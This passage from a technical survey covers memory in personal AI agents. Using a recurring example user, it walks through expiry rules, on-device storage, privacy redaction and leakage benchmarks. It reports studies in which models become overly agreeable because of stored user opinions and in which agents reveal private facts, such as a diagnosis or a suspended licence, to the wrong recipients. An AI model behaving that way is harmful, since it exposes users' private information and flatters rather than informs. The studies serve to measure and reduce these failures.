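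In a test with 475 sessions per question, the researchers limited how much text the store could keep. Accuracy was 70.1% with a limit of 200,000 tokens, 65.6% with 115,000, 49.2% with 50,000 and 38.8% with 25,000. Plain retrieval with no limit scored 71.2%. At Ruth's rate, the 200,000-token store would hold 67 days of unedited conversation and the 25,000-token store about eight. The comparison with plain retrieval probably favours the limited stores, because they supplied 35 records per question and plain retrieval supplied only 10.

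### Expiry rules and the allergy

Merging removes repetition, but a store also collects facts that nobody needs any more, which programs can delete by rule. An allergy that Ruth mentioned once is a good test of such rules, because it is old and seldom used, but the program must never delete it.

**Age.** Kerestecioglu and colleagues reduce the importance I of records that are waiting for a place in long-term storage:

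I(t) = I₀ × e^(−0.001t)

A record's importance halves about every 29 days. An allergy first rated 10 therefore falls below a new remark rated 2 after 67 days, and is safe only if the program has moved it to long-term storage by then. It may also get a low rating to begin with, because the length of a message counted most towards its importance in the researchers' tests, and "I'm allergic" is short. Recency was almost useless in those tests for telling substantial remarks from filler.

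A program can delete records that it has not retrieved for some months. This removes old hotel bookings, but it can also remove useful records that the search has missed. If requests for satay never retrieve the user's peanut allergy, the program treats that record as unused and may delete it. Putting the allergy in a profile that is included with every request prevents this, but the program then can't identify outdated items in the profile by how often they are used.

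MOSAIC gives each extracted value a confidence rating from 0 to 1, based on how directly the user stated it, how specific it is and whether it agrees with earlier values. If the rating is below 0.6, the agent asks the user to clarify instead of saving the value. Ruth stated her peanut allergy plainly, so the agent should save it. If she said that prawns "might not agree" with her, the rating would be low, and asking her about it would be much safer than deleting the remark.

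**Category.** The program can give each kind of fact its own lifetime, such as a day for a parking space, a year for a favourite café and no limit for an allergy. Of the four rules, only this one protects an allergy because it is an allergy, but the program has to classify it correctly. In Spencer's study, 75% of the facts checked ended up in the expected class. In one case, the program filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and a passing cold then replaced it. A designer could guard against this by having the program ask the user to confirm before it retires any allergy.

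### Rankings that change as the history grows

A size limit is also an expiry rule, because a full store has to delete something to make room. Spencer's July 2026 study followed the effects of a size limit over nine weeks. A program first wrote a script of facts for six invented users, including when each fact was true. A language model then turned the script into chats and emails, so the correct answers were set before the conversations were written. A different model answered questions after three, six and nine weeks, and the same model was used for every memory design.

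| Memory design | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short page that a model rewrites to fit a fixed size | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Embedding search over all records | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph of facts and their sources | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Graph combined with a short page | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |

The short page led at first but was well behind the graph by week 9, mainly because old content had been removed from it. On questions about the earliest weeks, the short page's score fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose from 94.4% to 100%. Embedding search deleted nothing, yet its score on the same questions fell from 88.9% to 70.4% because similar newer records displaced the old ones in the results. Removing old content did keep the short page at about 1,180 tokens read per question throughout, while that number grew by about half for the graph and the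 combined design.

A second judging model, from another company, was stricter, but its scores also showed the graph overtaking the short page, and for all six users. Its scores did not confirm that the combined design beat giving the model the whole history. At week 9, the first judge scored the combined design higher, 93.2% to 88.9%, but the second scored the whole history higher.

The longest history was only about 5,200 tokens, less than two days of Ruth's conversation, so the nine-week mark has no special meaning for her. The page began to lose facts when the history outgrew it, and a larger page would have lasted longer. A design can do well in a test that stops before that point and still fail her later.

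### Memories that intrude

A record can be true and up to date and still make an answer worse. If Ruth asks for a speech for a colleague's wedding, the speech should not mention her diagnosis. If she asks whether trains always pollute less than planes, her stored opinions should not decide the answer.

*PersistBench* tests both problems with 18 models, most of them from 2025. Each of its 500 cases gives the model a request and 4 to 16 stored memories. In 200 cases, memories from one part of the user's life could wrongly affect the answer to an unrelated request. In another 200, memories of the user's beliefs or self-image could make the model too agreeable. The remaining 100 require the model to use a memory, so a model can't do well by ignoring all its memories. In the first two groups, each model answered each case three times and failed the case if any answer was bad.

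| Model | Intrusion | Too agreeable | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers searched automatically for cases that made models fail, then had people check them for realism, so the failure rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But the memories did cause many of the failures. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between the intrusion cases, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of what it had been.

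Supplying fewer memories can reduce intrusion and excessive agreement, but it also makes the model miss more helpful memories. When the program passed on only memories with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the request, average intrusion fell from 50% to 0% and excessive agreement from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a separate model chose the memories, intrusion fell to 31% and these failures rose only from 19% to 27%, though excessive agreement hardly changed. Instructions to judge the relevance of each memory, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts, balanced these errors better than instructions to ignore memories by default.

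### Expiry and privacy

Deleting an outdated record often improves both efficiency and privacy. For example, after Ruth has dinner with Nora, the stored time and place mostly clutter later searches, and they reveal where Ruth spends her evenings.

Keeping superseded values lets the agent answer questions about the past and undo a wrong update, but it also leaves old personal data in the store. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store that keeps every earlier version and gives each new one its own text and embedding. In Yadav's tests on changing facts, retiring old values removed about 48% of the facts from normal searches, but MemStrata still kept them in its records. Retiring values this way makes searches cleaner but doesn't reduce what someone could get by copying the store.

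This hardly matters for the travel preference, but suppose a second doctor rules out Ruth's diagnosis. A store that keeps superseded records would then hold the wrong diagnosis, the correction and both dates. Kerestecioglu and colleagues describe a way to reduce old records in stages, from full text to a summary, then to the gist, and finally to a marker that records only that a memory existed. A designer could keep old travel preferences in full and reduce a withdrawn diagnosis to a marker at once. The program would also have to remove the diagnosis from any profile or summary that includes it, whether the record expires by rule or Ruth asks to have it deleted.

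## Running the memory on a phone or laptop

All the designs so far could run on a company's servers. If Ruth's memory store were on her own phone instead, no provider would need to keep a record of her diagnosis, and the agent could look up her allergy without an internet connection. But the phone would have to store the records and do at least some of the computing on battery power.

### How much space the records need

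Suppose a store holds 100,000 records, about four and a half years of Ruth's messages, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Programs normally use 32 bits, or four bytes, for each number, so the embeddings take

100,000 × 768 × 4 bytes = 307 MB

With 8 bits per number they take 77 MB, and with 1 bit 9.6 MB. The text adds 25 MB in every case.

Engineers call this kind of compression quantization. With 8 bits, the program rounds each number to one of 256 values. With 1 bit, it records only whether each number is positive or negative, so (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, −0.7) becomes 1, 0, 1, 0. It compares two records by counting the positions where they differ. This is fast, but *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) warns that similar texts can get identical codes.

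*HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) measured the effect on 33 embedding models in 551 search tasks. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Bits per number | Embeddings for 100,000 records | Change in score | Change with rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 307 MB | none | none |
| 8 | 77 MB | −1.95 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 9.6 MB | −6.50 | −0.93 |

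With rescoring, the program uses the compressed embeddings to pick 100 candidates, then ranks those using the original embeddings. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the device must also store the originals, so the 1-bit version needs 317 MB of storage in total. The 1-bit version still saves working memory, because the device keeps only 9.6 MB loaded and reads about 0.3 MB of original embeddings from storage for each search.

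Tateno's collections contained only about 10,000 documents each, and compression reduces search quality more in larger collections. In *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026), 2-bit embeddings lost 1% to 4% of search quality with 10,000 documents and 10% to 23% with 2.68 million. The collection of Ruth's own messages would stay near the smaller size for years.

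*LEANN* (2025) aims to keep its index below 5% of the size of the original data, but allows searches to take several seconds. *MobileRAG* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2025) loads only parts of the index into working memory. *ScrapMem* (2026) keeps recent records in full detail and stores older ones at lower quality. *MicroNN* (2025) points out that heavy writing wears out a device's flash storage.

By these figures, Ruth's conversations would fit easily on a modern phone. Space becomes a problem if the agent also has to remember the web pages, articles and documents she opens.

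### EPIC: storing what bears on a preference

*From Volume to Value* (Lee, Kim and Gong, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes keeping only material related to the user's preferences. Its system, EPIC, takes a list of preferences and a stream of text passages of about 100 words each, and processes them in four steps.

First, a filter compares the embedding of each passage x with that of each preference p. It keeps the passage if at least one preference satisfies

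cos(E(x), E(p)) ≥ 0.3

where E(x) is the embedding of x, scaled to length 1. This step needs no language model.

Second, a language model reads each remaining passage along with the preferences that passage matched. It decides whether to keep the passage, gives a reason and lists which of those preferences apply.

Third, the model writes a short instruction for each pair of passage and preference, explaining how to use the passage for this user. In one of the paper's examples, the user will consider only electric cars, and a passage on the history of the Volkswagen Beetle mentions a kit for converting old Beetles to electric power. The instruction is to focus on the kit. EPIC stores the passage but indexes it by the embedding of the instruction, so a search for electric cars can find the passage even though it is mostly about petrol cars.

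Fourth, when a request q arrives, EPIC finds the preference p* with the most similar embedding and moves the request's embedding towards it:

q̃ = (E(q) + E(p*)) / ‖E(q) + E(p*)‖

The division restores the length to 1. EPIC then retrieves the passages whose instructions have embeddings closest to q̃. Suppose Ruth's dinner request has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and her allergy (0.8, 0.6), as in the earlier example. The new embedding is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. An instruction about peanuts in satay, with the embedding (0.96, 0.28), scores 0.80 against the original request and 0.88 against the new embedding.

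This takes almost no time, but it uses only one preference. If Ruth also likes spicy food, and that preference is closer than the allergy to a request for a Thai dinner, the search shifts towards chillies and the allergy does not affect it.

### Accuracy and size

Lee and colleagues tested EPIC on four sets of questions. PrefWiki asks for recommendations and PrefRQ poses debate questions, both with Wikipedia as the source. PrefELI5 asks for explanations using web pages, and PrefEval uses old chat logs. Each simulated user has ten preferences. A judging model rejects any answer that ignores the preference, invents one, contradicts one it has just acknowledged or fails to help. It does not check whether the answer's facts are correct.

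These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model:

| Method | PrefWiki | PrefRQ | PrefELI5 | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 38.6% | 64.2% | 69.0% | 28.0% |
| Contriever (embedding search) | 40.9% | 68.1% | 69.5% | 27.9% |
| NV-Embed-v2 (larger embeddings) | 44.5% | 70.2% | 69.9% | 30.9% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 42.9% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 33.0% |
| Pref-QR (rewrites the request to fit the preferences) | 39.7% | 71.3% | 69.6% | 34.2% |
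| EPIC | 54.1% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 65.6% |

EPIC also came first on all four tests with two other answering models. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 1.7 points on PrefRQ with the small Qwen3-4B to 48.1 points on PrefEval with gpt-oss-20b.

Adding the steps one at a time shows what each contributes:

| Version | PrefWiki size | PrefWiki accuracy | PrefEval size | PrefEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
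| Index everything | 142.16 MB | 40.9% | 59.31 MB | 27.9% |
| Similarity filter only | 1.83 MB | 37.3% | 15.01 MB | 27.9% |
| Filter, model check and instructions | 0.27 MB | 52.5% | 0.37 MB | 61.6% |
| All steps, including the adjusted request | 0.27 MB | 54.1% | 0.37 MB | 65.6% |

The filter removes most of the data but doesn't improve the answers. Nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from the model's check and the instructions. The researchers added these at the same time, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

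The paper's headline figure, a 2,404-fold reduction in memory, comes from comparing EPIC's 0.27 MB on PrefWiki with 648.96 MB for NV-Embed-v2, whose embeddings are more than five times as long as EPIC's. Compared with Contriever, which uses the same embeddings as EPIC, the reduction is 527-fold. Two other methods compress the index but keep every passage. They used 29 and 30 MB, about 110 times as much as EPIC, and scored about 41%.

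All of these sizes are small enough for a phone, because the test used only 10,000 Wikipedia articles. If both stores grew in proportion to the number of articles, indexing all 6.9 million would take about 99 GB with Contriever and 190 MB with EPIC. The sizes exclude the language model. EPIC's device tests used a model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which comes to about 2 GB.

The researchers timed EPIC on a small computer for embedded systems, a laptop and a folding phone:

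| Time in milliseconds | Jetson Orin Nano | MacBook Pro M4 | Galaxy Z Flip 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, per request | 29.35 | 5.23 | 5.21 |
| Indexing, per passage | 102.67 | 51.42 | 249.76 |
| Of which, model check and instructions | 70.73 | 47.09 | 245.65 |

The indexing times are averages over all passages, including those that never reach the language model. EPIC calls the model 0.22 times per passage on average, so each call on the phone takes about 1.1 seconds. At the average rate, the phone could index Ruth's 60 or so messages a day in 15 seconds, but would take nearly three hours to index the 39,920 passages in PrefWiki.

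### What EPIC takes for granted

EPIC does not work out what the user prefers. Lee and colleagues assume that the user or another program has already supplied a correct list of preferences. Producing that list is hard, as the tests of preference extraction described earlier showed. If the list wrongly says that Ruth is vegetarian, EPIC will select her reading to match.

The result tables also have no separate row for the simple alternative of including all ten preferences with every request and searching an ordinary index. Ten short preferences would take perhaps 200 tokens. This comparison would have been useful because a short profile did so well in Li and colleagues' tests of hidden allergies.

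The threshold of 0.3 gives up a lot of accuracy on some tests. These are the results on PrefWiki, with the model's processing time measured on a server:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Size | Model time for indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 60.9% | 1.61 MB | 2,294 s |
| 0.2 | 71.7% | 1.89 MB | 1,209 s |
| 0.3 | 54.1% | 0.27 MB | 158 s |
| 0.4 | 48.2% | 0.01 MB | 1.5 s |

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 adds 17.6 points of accuracy. It takes an extra 1.6 MB, which any phone can spare, but the language model has to do nearly eight times as much work. On PrefEval the gain is 11.9 points, and on the other two tests the threshold makes little difference. A designer could use 0.2 and have the phone do the indexing overnight while it charges.

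A strict filter can also discard something the user needs later. If EPIC drops an article about airline baggage in March because Ruth prefers trains, it cannot recover it when she starts flying in September. The researchers tested changing preferences on the Jetson, adding and removing them at random as new passages arrived. EPIC stayed more accurate than Contriever, and its memory use hardly grew. But new passages kept arriving in that test, whereas Ruth may read an article only once. The researchers acknowledge that strict filtering can remove useful evidence and suggest falling back on a broader search when a request matches no preference well.

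Lee and colleagues present EPIC as protecting privacy because the data stays on the device, but they tested only accuracy, storage and speed. They did not measure how often private information reaches the wrong person or how much an app or a thief could read. EPIC's store contains the user's preferences in plain text, so its small size does not mean it reveals little.

### From finding a record to answering

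EPIC's 5 milliseconds on the phone cover only the search. In *SmartRAG*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the whole process on two high-end phones with 16 GB of RAM. Their system uses a small program to pick out names and relations and write them to a graph. The system calls a language model only for harder tasks, such as planning a search and composing the answer.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the faster phone, the median wait for the first word of an answer was 36.9 seconds, and writing the answer took another 8.6 seconds. The model spent most of the wait processing the retrieved text, so each additional record makes the wait on a phone noticeably longer. The system used 4.1 to 5.5 GB of RAM with this model and 6.5 to 6.8 GB with a 4-billion-parameter model, which was also slower. Jiang and colleagues chose cautious settings that left some of the hardware idle, so a better-tuned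 system could be faster.

The small model benefited from having a memory. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, it answered 14.2% correctly without retrieval, 41.6% with plain retrieval and 63.9% with SmartRAG. However, these were encyclopaedia questions, not questions about a user's life.

The faster phone drew an average of 2.85 watts while answering, so a 45-second answer used about 0.036 watt-hours. Fifty such answers a day would use 1.8 watt-hours, or 9% of a 20 watt-hour battery. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) found that phones use three times as much energy on average as servers that process many requests together. In a test of polishing text, *EnerInfer* (2026) found that a phone drew at least 1.38 times as much power when running the model itself as when using a cloud model.

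Energy use also depends on the processor. In *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU* (2026), a laptop's neural processor, a chip designed to run neural networks, used 12.3 times less energy than the main processor for indexing and 4 times less for answering.

Phones have no fans, so heat builds up when they run a model repeatedly. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, ran the same short request 20 times on each device. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its top speed within three runs and settled at around 24 tokens a second. A Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% over the 20 runs and settled at around 10. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) explains that slowing down limits the heat but doesn't necessarily save energy, because the phone works for longer. It recommends switching to a smaller model when the phone gets hot.

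Even 10 tokens a second is about twice as fast as people read, according to a figure cited in *EnerInfer*. Ruth would therefore mind the slower writing much less than the half-minute wait before the first word. Retrieving fewer and shorter records would shorten that wait more than a faster search would.

### A year of phone use

Most memory tests consist of conversations, but a phone also holds calendar entries, bills, notes and photographs. In *Mobile Experiences*, Xue, Deng and colleagues (2026) present MobileMem, a test they built with the phone maker OPPO around roughly a year of this material. Only part of the data is real, though the paper describes it as authentic. Two volunteers gave interviews and let the researchers record which apps they used and when, along with details such as location and network status. The researchers did not collect what the volunteers wrote, and instead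 used language models to generate notes, bills and conversations that fit each person's profile and pattern of use.

Nine systems answered questions about the result. The table shows their scores with GPT-5.4-mini and the tokens that they used to build each user's memory:

| System | Correct answers | Tokens to build the memory |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 80.1% | 2.7 million |
| A-MEM | 78.4% | 11.2 million |
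| MemOS | 74.0% | 5.4 million |
| EverMemOS | 61.2% | 11.2 million |
| Full context, limited to 128,000 tokens | 45.2% | 0 |
| Mem0 | 42.6% | 2.5 million |
| Mem0 with a graph | 41.8% | 2.5 million |
| Plain embedding search | 37.5% | 0 |
| LangMem | 30.3% | 5.2 million |

The two best systems keep the original text and add links or keywords that help search distinguish similar records. HippoRAG 2 scored more than twice as high as plain search, although it had almost no advantage on LoCoMo. Phone records contain many near-duplicates, which may explain the difference. Mem0 failed mostly because its extraction focuses on what the user says, so it often missed facts in messages from apps. If Ruth's train booking arrives as an app notification, such a system may never record it.

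The best systems were worse at recognising questions that had no answer in the records. HippoRAG 2 got 50.9% of these right and A-MEM 43.4%, while MemOS and LangMem both got 63.2%.

A second version, MobileMem-Omni, adds pictures. It has 19,060 generated images and 16 users, half based on interviews with volunteers and half invented. The best system, EverMemOS, scored 39.4% with GPT-5.4-mini. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, the best score was 27.1%. The judging model agreed with human judges only 80.7% of the time, so small differences between systems mean little.

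MobileMem tests memory of phone-like data. The systems did not run on phones, but their token counts give a rough idea of the work a phone would have to do. HippoRAG 2 generated about 587,000 tokens per user, which would take 16 hours at the Galaxy's 10 tokens a second. Spread over a year, that is less than three minutes a day, plus the time to read the input. A phone could plausibly do this while charging, though a model small enough to run on it might build a worse memory.

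### Dividing the work between device and cloud

Since searching takes little computation and answering is slow, a designer can keep the store on the phone and send only the retrieved records to a larger model in the cloud. This avoids most of the wait and gives Ruth a more capable model. The provider never receives the complete store at once, but it receives whatever the search returns. With 50 requests a day and ten records per request, the phone sends 500 copies of records a day. It sends her most useful records, such as the allergy, repeatedly, and the diagnosis whenever it ranks high enough in the search.

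*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this exposure by replacing private details before anything leaves the device. A small model on the phone finds each detail, labels its type and substitutes a placeholder such as EMAIL_1. The phone keeps a table that matches placeholders to real values. The cloud model and its memory store work with the placeholders, and the phone puts the real values back into the answer.

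The system sorts information into four levels. The lowest covers general tastes and habits, which go to the cloud unchanged. The second covers details that identify a person, the third details that could cause serious harm, such as medical records, and the fourth passwords and other means of access. Users can choose which levels to hide. Ruth's preference for trains would reach the provider in readable form, while her diagnosis would become a placeholder.

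In tests with three memory systems, this reduced the usefulness of answers by no more than 1.6%. The largest detection model had an F1 score of 86.0% on the researchers' own test, which is dense with private details, and 94.5% on conversations from PersonaMem-v2. It still misses or mislabels some details, and the missed ones go to the cloud. Chen and colleagues measured privacy by how well the model detects these details, but didn't test whether an attacker could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text. Detection took about 2 seconds per message on the harder test using a server's graphics processor, and would probably take longer on a phone.

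Placeholders work well when the cloud model only has to repeat a value, but less well when it has to reason about the value. Ruth's letter to her insurer can mention DIAGNOSIS_1, and the phone can fill in the diagnosis. But if the model receives only "Ruth is allergic to ALLERGEN_1", it could suggest satay. To prevent this, she would have to let the cloud model see the allergy or have a model on the phone check its suggestions.

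Hiding a value from the cloud also doesn't control where it goes afterwards. If the cloud model includes DIAGNOSIS_1 in a draft to Ruth's manager, the phone will replace it with the real diagnosis.

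## When the agent tells the wrong person

Ruth asks her agent to write two letters, one introducing her to a new doctor and one asking her landlord to repair the boiler. Her diagnosis belongs only in the letter to the doctor, but the agent uses the same memory store for both. It could therefore reveal the diagnosis to her landlord even if nobody has stolen data or tricked the agent.

### The norms of a setting

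A label such as "private" on the record isn't enough for the agent to decide whether to share a fact, because the same fact can be appropriate in one letter and inappropriate in the other. Under Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) lists five elements that describe a flow. The last is the transmission principle, which means the terms on which one party passes information to another.

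| Element | Letter to the doctor | Letter to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ruth | Ruth |
| Sender | Ruth, through her agent | Ruth, through her agent |
| Recipient | Doctor | Landlord |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | None that covers medical facts |

The purpose of the message matters too. If Ruth asked the landlord for a handrail because of her condition, some mention of her health would be appropriate, though probably not the name of the disease. The agent therefore has to decide what to disclose in each message.

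### Ordinary messages that reveal too much

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can decide which facts about a user to share with whom. They generated ten fictional users with an average of 147 facts each, covering areas such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. Each user had about 46 tasks with a purpose and a recipient, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. For every task, the model received all the user's facts and wrote a message to the recipient.

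That makes about 67,000 pairs of fact and task, too many to label by hand, so GPT-5 labelled them in the role of three kinds of people known from privacy surveys: those who distrust organisations, those who weigh benefits against risks, and those who worry little. It labelled each pair ten times in each role, and the researchers counted only the pairs on which all three roles agreed. On average, a message needed about 7 facts and should have left out 84. The remaining facts were not counted.

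Completeness measures the share of needed facts that a message includes. The violation rate measures the share of a user's facts that the model reveals where it should not, at least once, when it answers every task five times.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
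| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69% does not mean that 69% of messages contained a leak. A fact counts as leaked if it appears in a single wrong message out of as many as 230. If a model had a 1% chance p of wrongly including Ruth's diagnosis in any one message, its chance of doing so at least once in n messages would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

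or 33% after 40 messages and 90% after 230. GPT-5 shows this build-up. With one answer per task, it had revealed 0.1% of the facts improperly after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five answers per task the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts when it received the same prompt again. One clean draft therefore tells Ruth little about the next.

In a message about a lease, a model told the landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and in one about benefits, a model gave the personnel office the case number of a divorce. Models also often chose the right subject but included too much detail. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts it needed, but it also revealed 14.3% of those it should have withheld. When the researchers lengthened the memory by adding only facts that the messages should leave out, violations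 rose steadily and completeness stayed the same.

The test may understate leaks, because the judging model counted only facts stated in full and ignored hints. It may also give GPT-5 too good a score, because GPT-5 supplied the labels. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, but other tests suggest that the problem persists in newer ones. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, reports violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% for workplace agents built on frontier models. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, by Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reports results from PersistBench, the test of intruding memories described earlier, for seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. On average, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life affected the answer in 56.2% of cases. This percentage is not comparable with those in the table, because PersistBench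 uses cases selected to be hard and measures replies to the user.

Ruth can catch a bad draft if she reads it before it goes out, but an agent with an email tool may send it before she sees it. The section on inspecting stored data describes a test in which an assistant emailed such data.

### Facts that reveal more together

A program could mark the diagnosis as sensitive when Ruth mentions it, but she may never mention it. Suppose she asks the agent to note an appointment on 12 May and pastes a booking code into another chat. Months later, she asks it to summarise a hospital leaflet in which the code stands for a particular clinic. Only the three conversations together reveal that Ruth is attending that clinic on 12 May. The agent could work this out and mention the clinic when it asks her manager for the day off.

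Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built a test called MemJoin from 288 synthetic cases of this kind. Each case spreads the connection between a person, a sensitive service, a place and a date over several sessions. Three checking models had to agree that no single session revealed the connection, and at least two had to find it in the whole history. A memory system then processed the sessions and returned at most five records for an ordinary task that did not need the connection. The answering model, Qwen3.5-9B, was instructed not to volunteer private facts and answered three times. A case counted as disclosed if at least two answers stated the full connection.

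| What the model received | Cases disclosed | Inputs with service, place and date |
|---|---|---|
| Records from LangMem | 5.9% | 60.2% |
| Records from MemoryBank | 8.7% | 98.4% |
| Records from Mem0 | 9.4% | 64.8% |
| Records from SimpleMem | 9.4% | 81.5% |
| Records from MemGPT | 11.1% | 100% |
| Records from A-Mem | 13.9% | 100% |
| Full history | 22.9% | 100% |
| No history | 0% | 0% |

LangMem looks the most private, largely because it lost information. When all three details reached the model, 13.8% of answers with LangMem disclosed the connection, about the same as with A-Mem (14.4%).

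To disclose private information, the model must have the details and connect them to the same person. The researchers took names and codes that appeared in several records and replaced them with a different label in each place. In 207 cases where the service, place and date remained visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. But a memory system can also make connections easier to see. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed information with A-Mem, it did not do so when it read the full history.

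These results are for small and medium-sized models. Across twelve settings of seven models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, disclosure ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. Qwen3.5-9B also met the test's criteria for completing the task in at most about a fifth of cases, so the figures partly reflect a model that struggled with the task.

### Remembered details draw out more

Memory also changes what users say. Suppose Ruth asks for a lunch recipe, and the agent suggests something filling because she takes her tablets with food. She replies that she now takes them twice a day, since the hospital raised the dose. The agent has not told anyone else, but it now has more stored information that it could reveal in a later message.

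*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) measured this effect with 300 simulated users. Each had 24 attributes, including age, income, citizenship and disability, taken from one respondent to a US census survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users in 80 sessions with an assistant. Both versions of the assistant stored summaries of their sessions, but only one could read the summaries of earlier sessions. At the end, the model behind the assistant tried to infer all 24 attributes from the summaries. Leakage here means the share it inferred correctly, with less weight on attributes that largely duplicate others.

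| Assistant's model | Leakage without memory | Leakage with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | 60% |

Most of the leakage would have happened even without memory, but letting the assistant consult its memory added five to eight points, and this difference generally grew over the sessions.

The timing suggests that the assistant's replies led users to state attributes more often with memory. In sessions 40 to 80, users' opening messages stated an attribute about equally often with and without memory. After the assistant had replied, 18.5% of user messages stated one with memory, compared with 12.1% without. With memory, 38.1% of the assistant's replies stated or assumed something known only from an earlier session. Users often confirmed these details or added to them, and the next summary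 recorded what they said.

The researchers then removed all such mentions from the replies for ten sessions. Newly inferred attributes fell from 96 to 58 per 1,000. First disclosures fell 2.3 times as much as expected from the effect on the user's next message alone. An early mention therefore seems to lead to more mentions, each giving the user another occasion to reveal something.

Users cannot easily stop this. Correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and declining to discuss a subject can also reveal information. In simulated conversations where users avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those with it. After a refusal, the model's guesses were right more often for uninsured users (41% instead of 27%) and less often for insured users (71% instead of 90%). The researchers did not assign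 the refusals at random, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the change.

They also ran a pilot in which eight people held 30 sessions each and were told not to state any of eight attributes. By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of them for each person. For every participant, it inferred more attributes for the first time in sessions with memory than in sessions without it. With only eight people, the pilot can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

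### What an agent's choices give away

An agent can also reveal a fact by acting on it. If Ruth's agent arranges a lunch with a colleague and turns down every restaurant that cooks in peanut oil, the colleague may guess that Ruth has a peanut allergy.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied how much an outsider could learn this way. The outsider deals with the agent as a collaborator or service provider would, makes only ordinary requests, and sees only the agent's answers and visible actions. The method compared the agent's choices across requests to infer what it had stored about the user, and achieved an F1 score of 0.619. The best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100. The test covered four collections of tasks and three memory systems.

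The method also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with an average score of 0.500 after at most three requests, compared with 0.180 for the next best method. These tests used synthetic users and only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had confirmed that each fact was in the service's memory. The score therefore does not show how much of a whole memory store an outsider could recover.

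Defences reduced the problem, but with some loss of task performance. With two methods that check each response separately, the outsider still reached about 65% and 90% of the undefended score after 16 follow-up requests. A third method compares each choice with the one the agent would make without memory, and withholds choices that reveal too much. It lowered the average F1 score to 0.187, but it had the lowest task score on PersonaMem-v2, at 0.48 compared with 0.66 and 0.68 for the other two. This conflict is hard to avoid in a personalised agent, because refusing peanut oil protects Ruth but is also evidence of her allergy.

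### Instructions and filters

The simplest remedy is to change the agent's instructions. Kaneko and colleagues told the agent not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. It could still use what the user had requested, tried or preferred before. They compared this with methods that remove revealing details from the user's messages or from the stored summaries. A model rated replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence, meaning how well they fit what the user said in earlier sessions.

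| Version | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Instruction to the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Anonymised summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Anonymised user messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Filter for stated attributes | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Filter for stated or hinted attributes | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |

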